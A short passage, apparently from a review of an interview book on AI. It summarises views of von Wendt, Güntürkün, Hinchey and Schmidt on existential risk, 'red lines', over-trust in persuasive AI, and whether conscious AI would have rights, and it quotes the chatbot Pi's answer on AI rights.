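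According to Steffen and colleagues, von Wendt warns of existential risks and sees the rush toward AGI and people's poor understanding of AI as major threats. He wants researchers to identify "red lines" that developers must not cross, as he had told Heil in 2024. He also warns that people trust AI too much because it can be eloquent and persuasive even when it is wrong. Elsewhere in the book, the biopsychologist Onur Güntürkün rejects the idea of machines taking over and worries more about exploitation, and the software engineer Mike Hinchey sees AI as a tool for serving humanity.

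Von Wendt also discusses how people should treat AI systems that might be conscious, and whether such systems would have rights. These questions are closer to Manuel's situation than to Virtua's. The philosopher Eva Schmidt raises the same concern in her interview. The editors also put their questions to Inflection AI's chatbot Pi, which answered that current AI does not warrant human-like rights.
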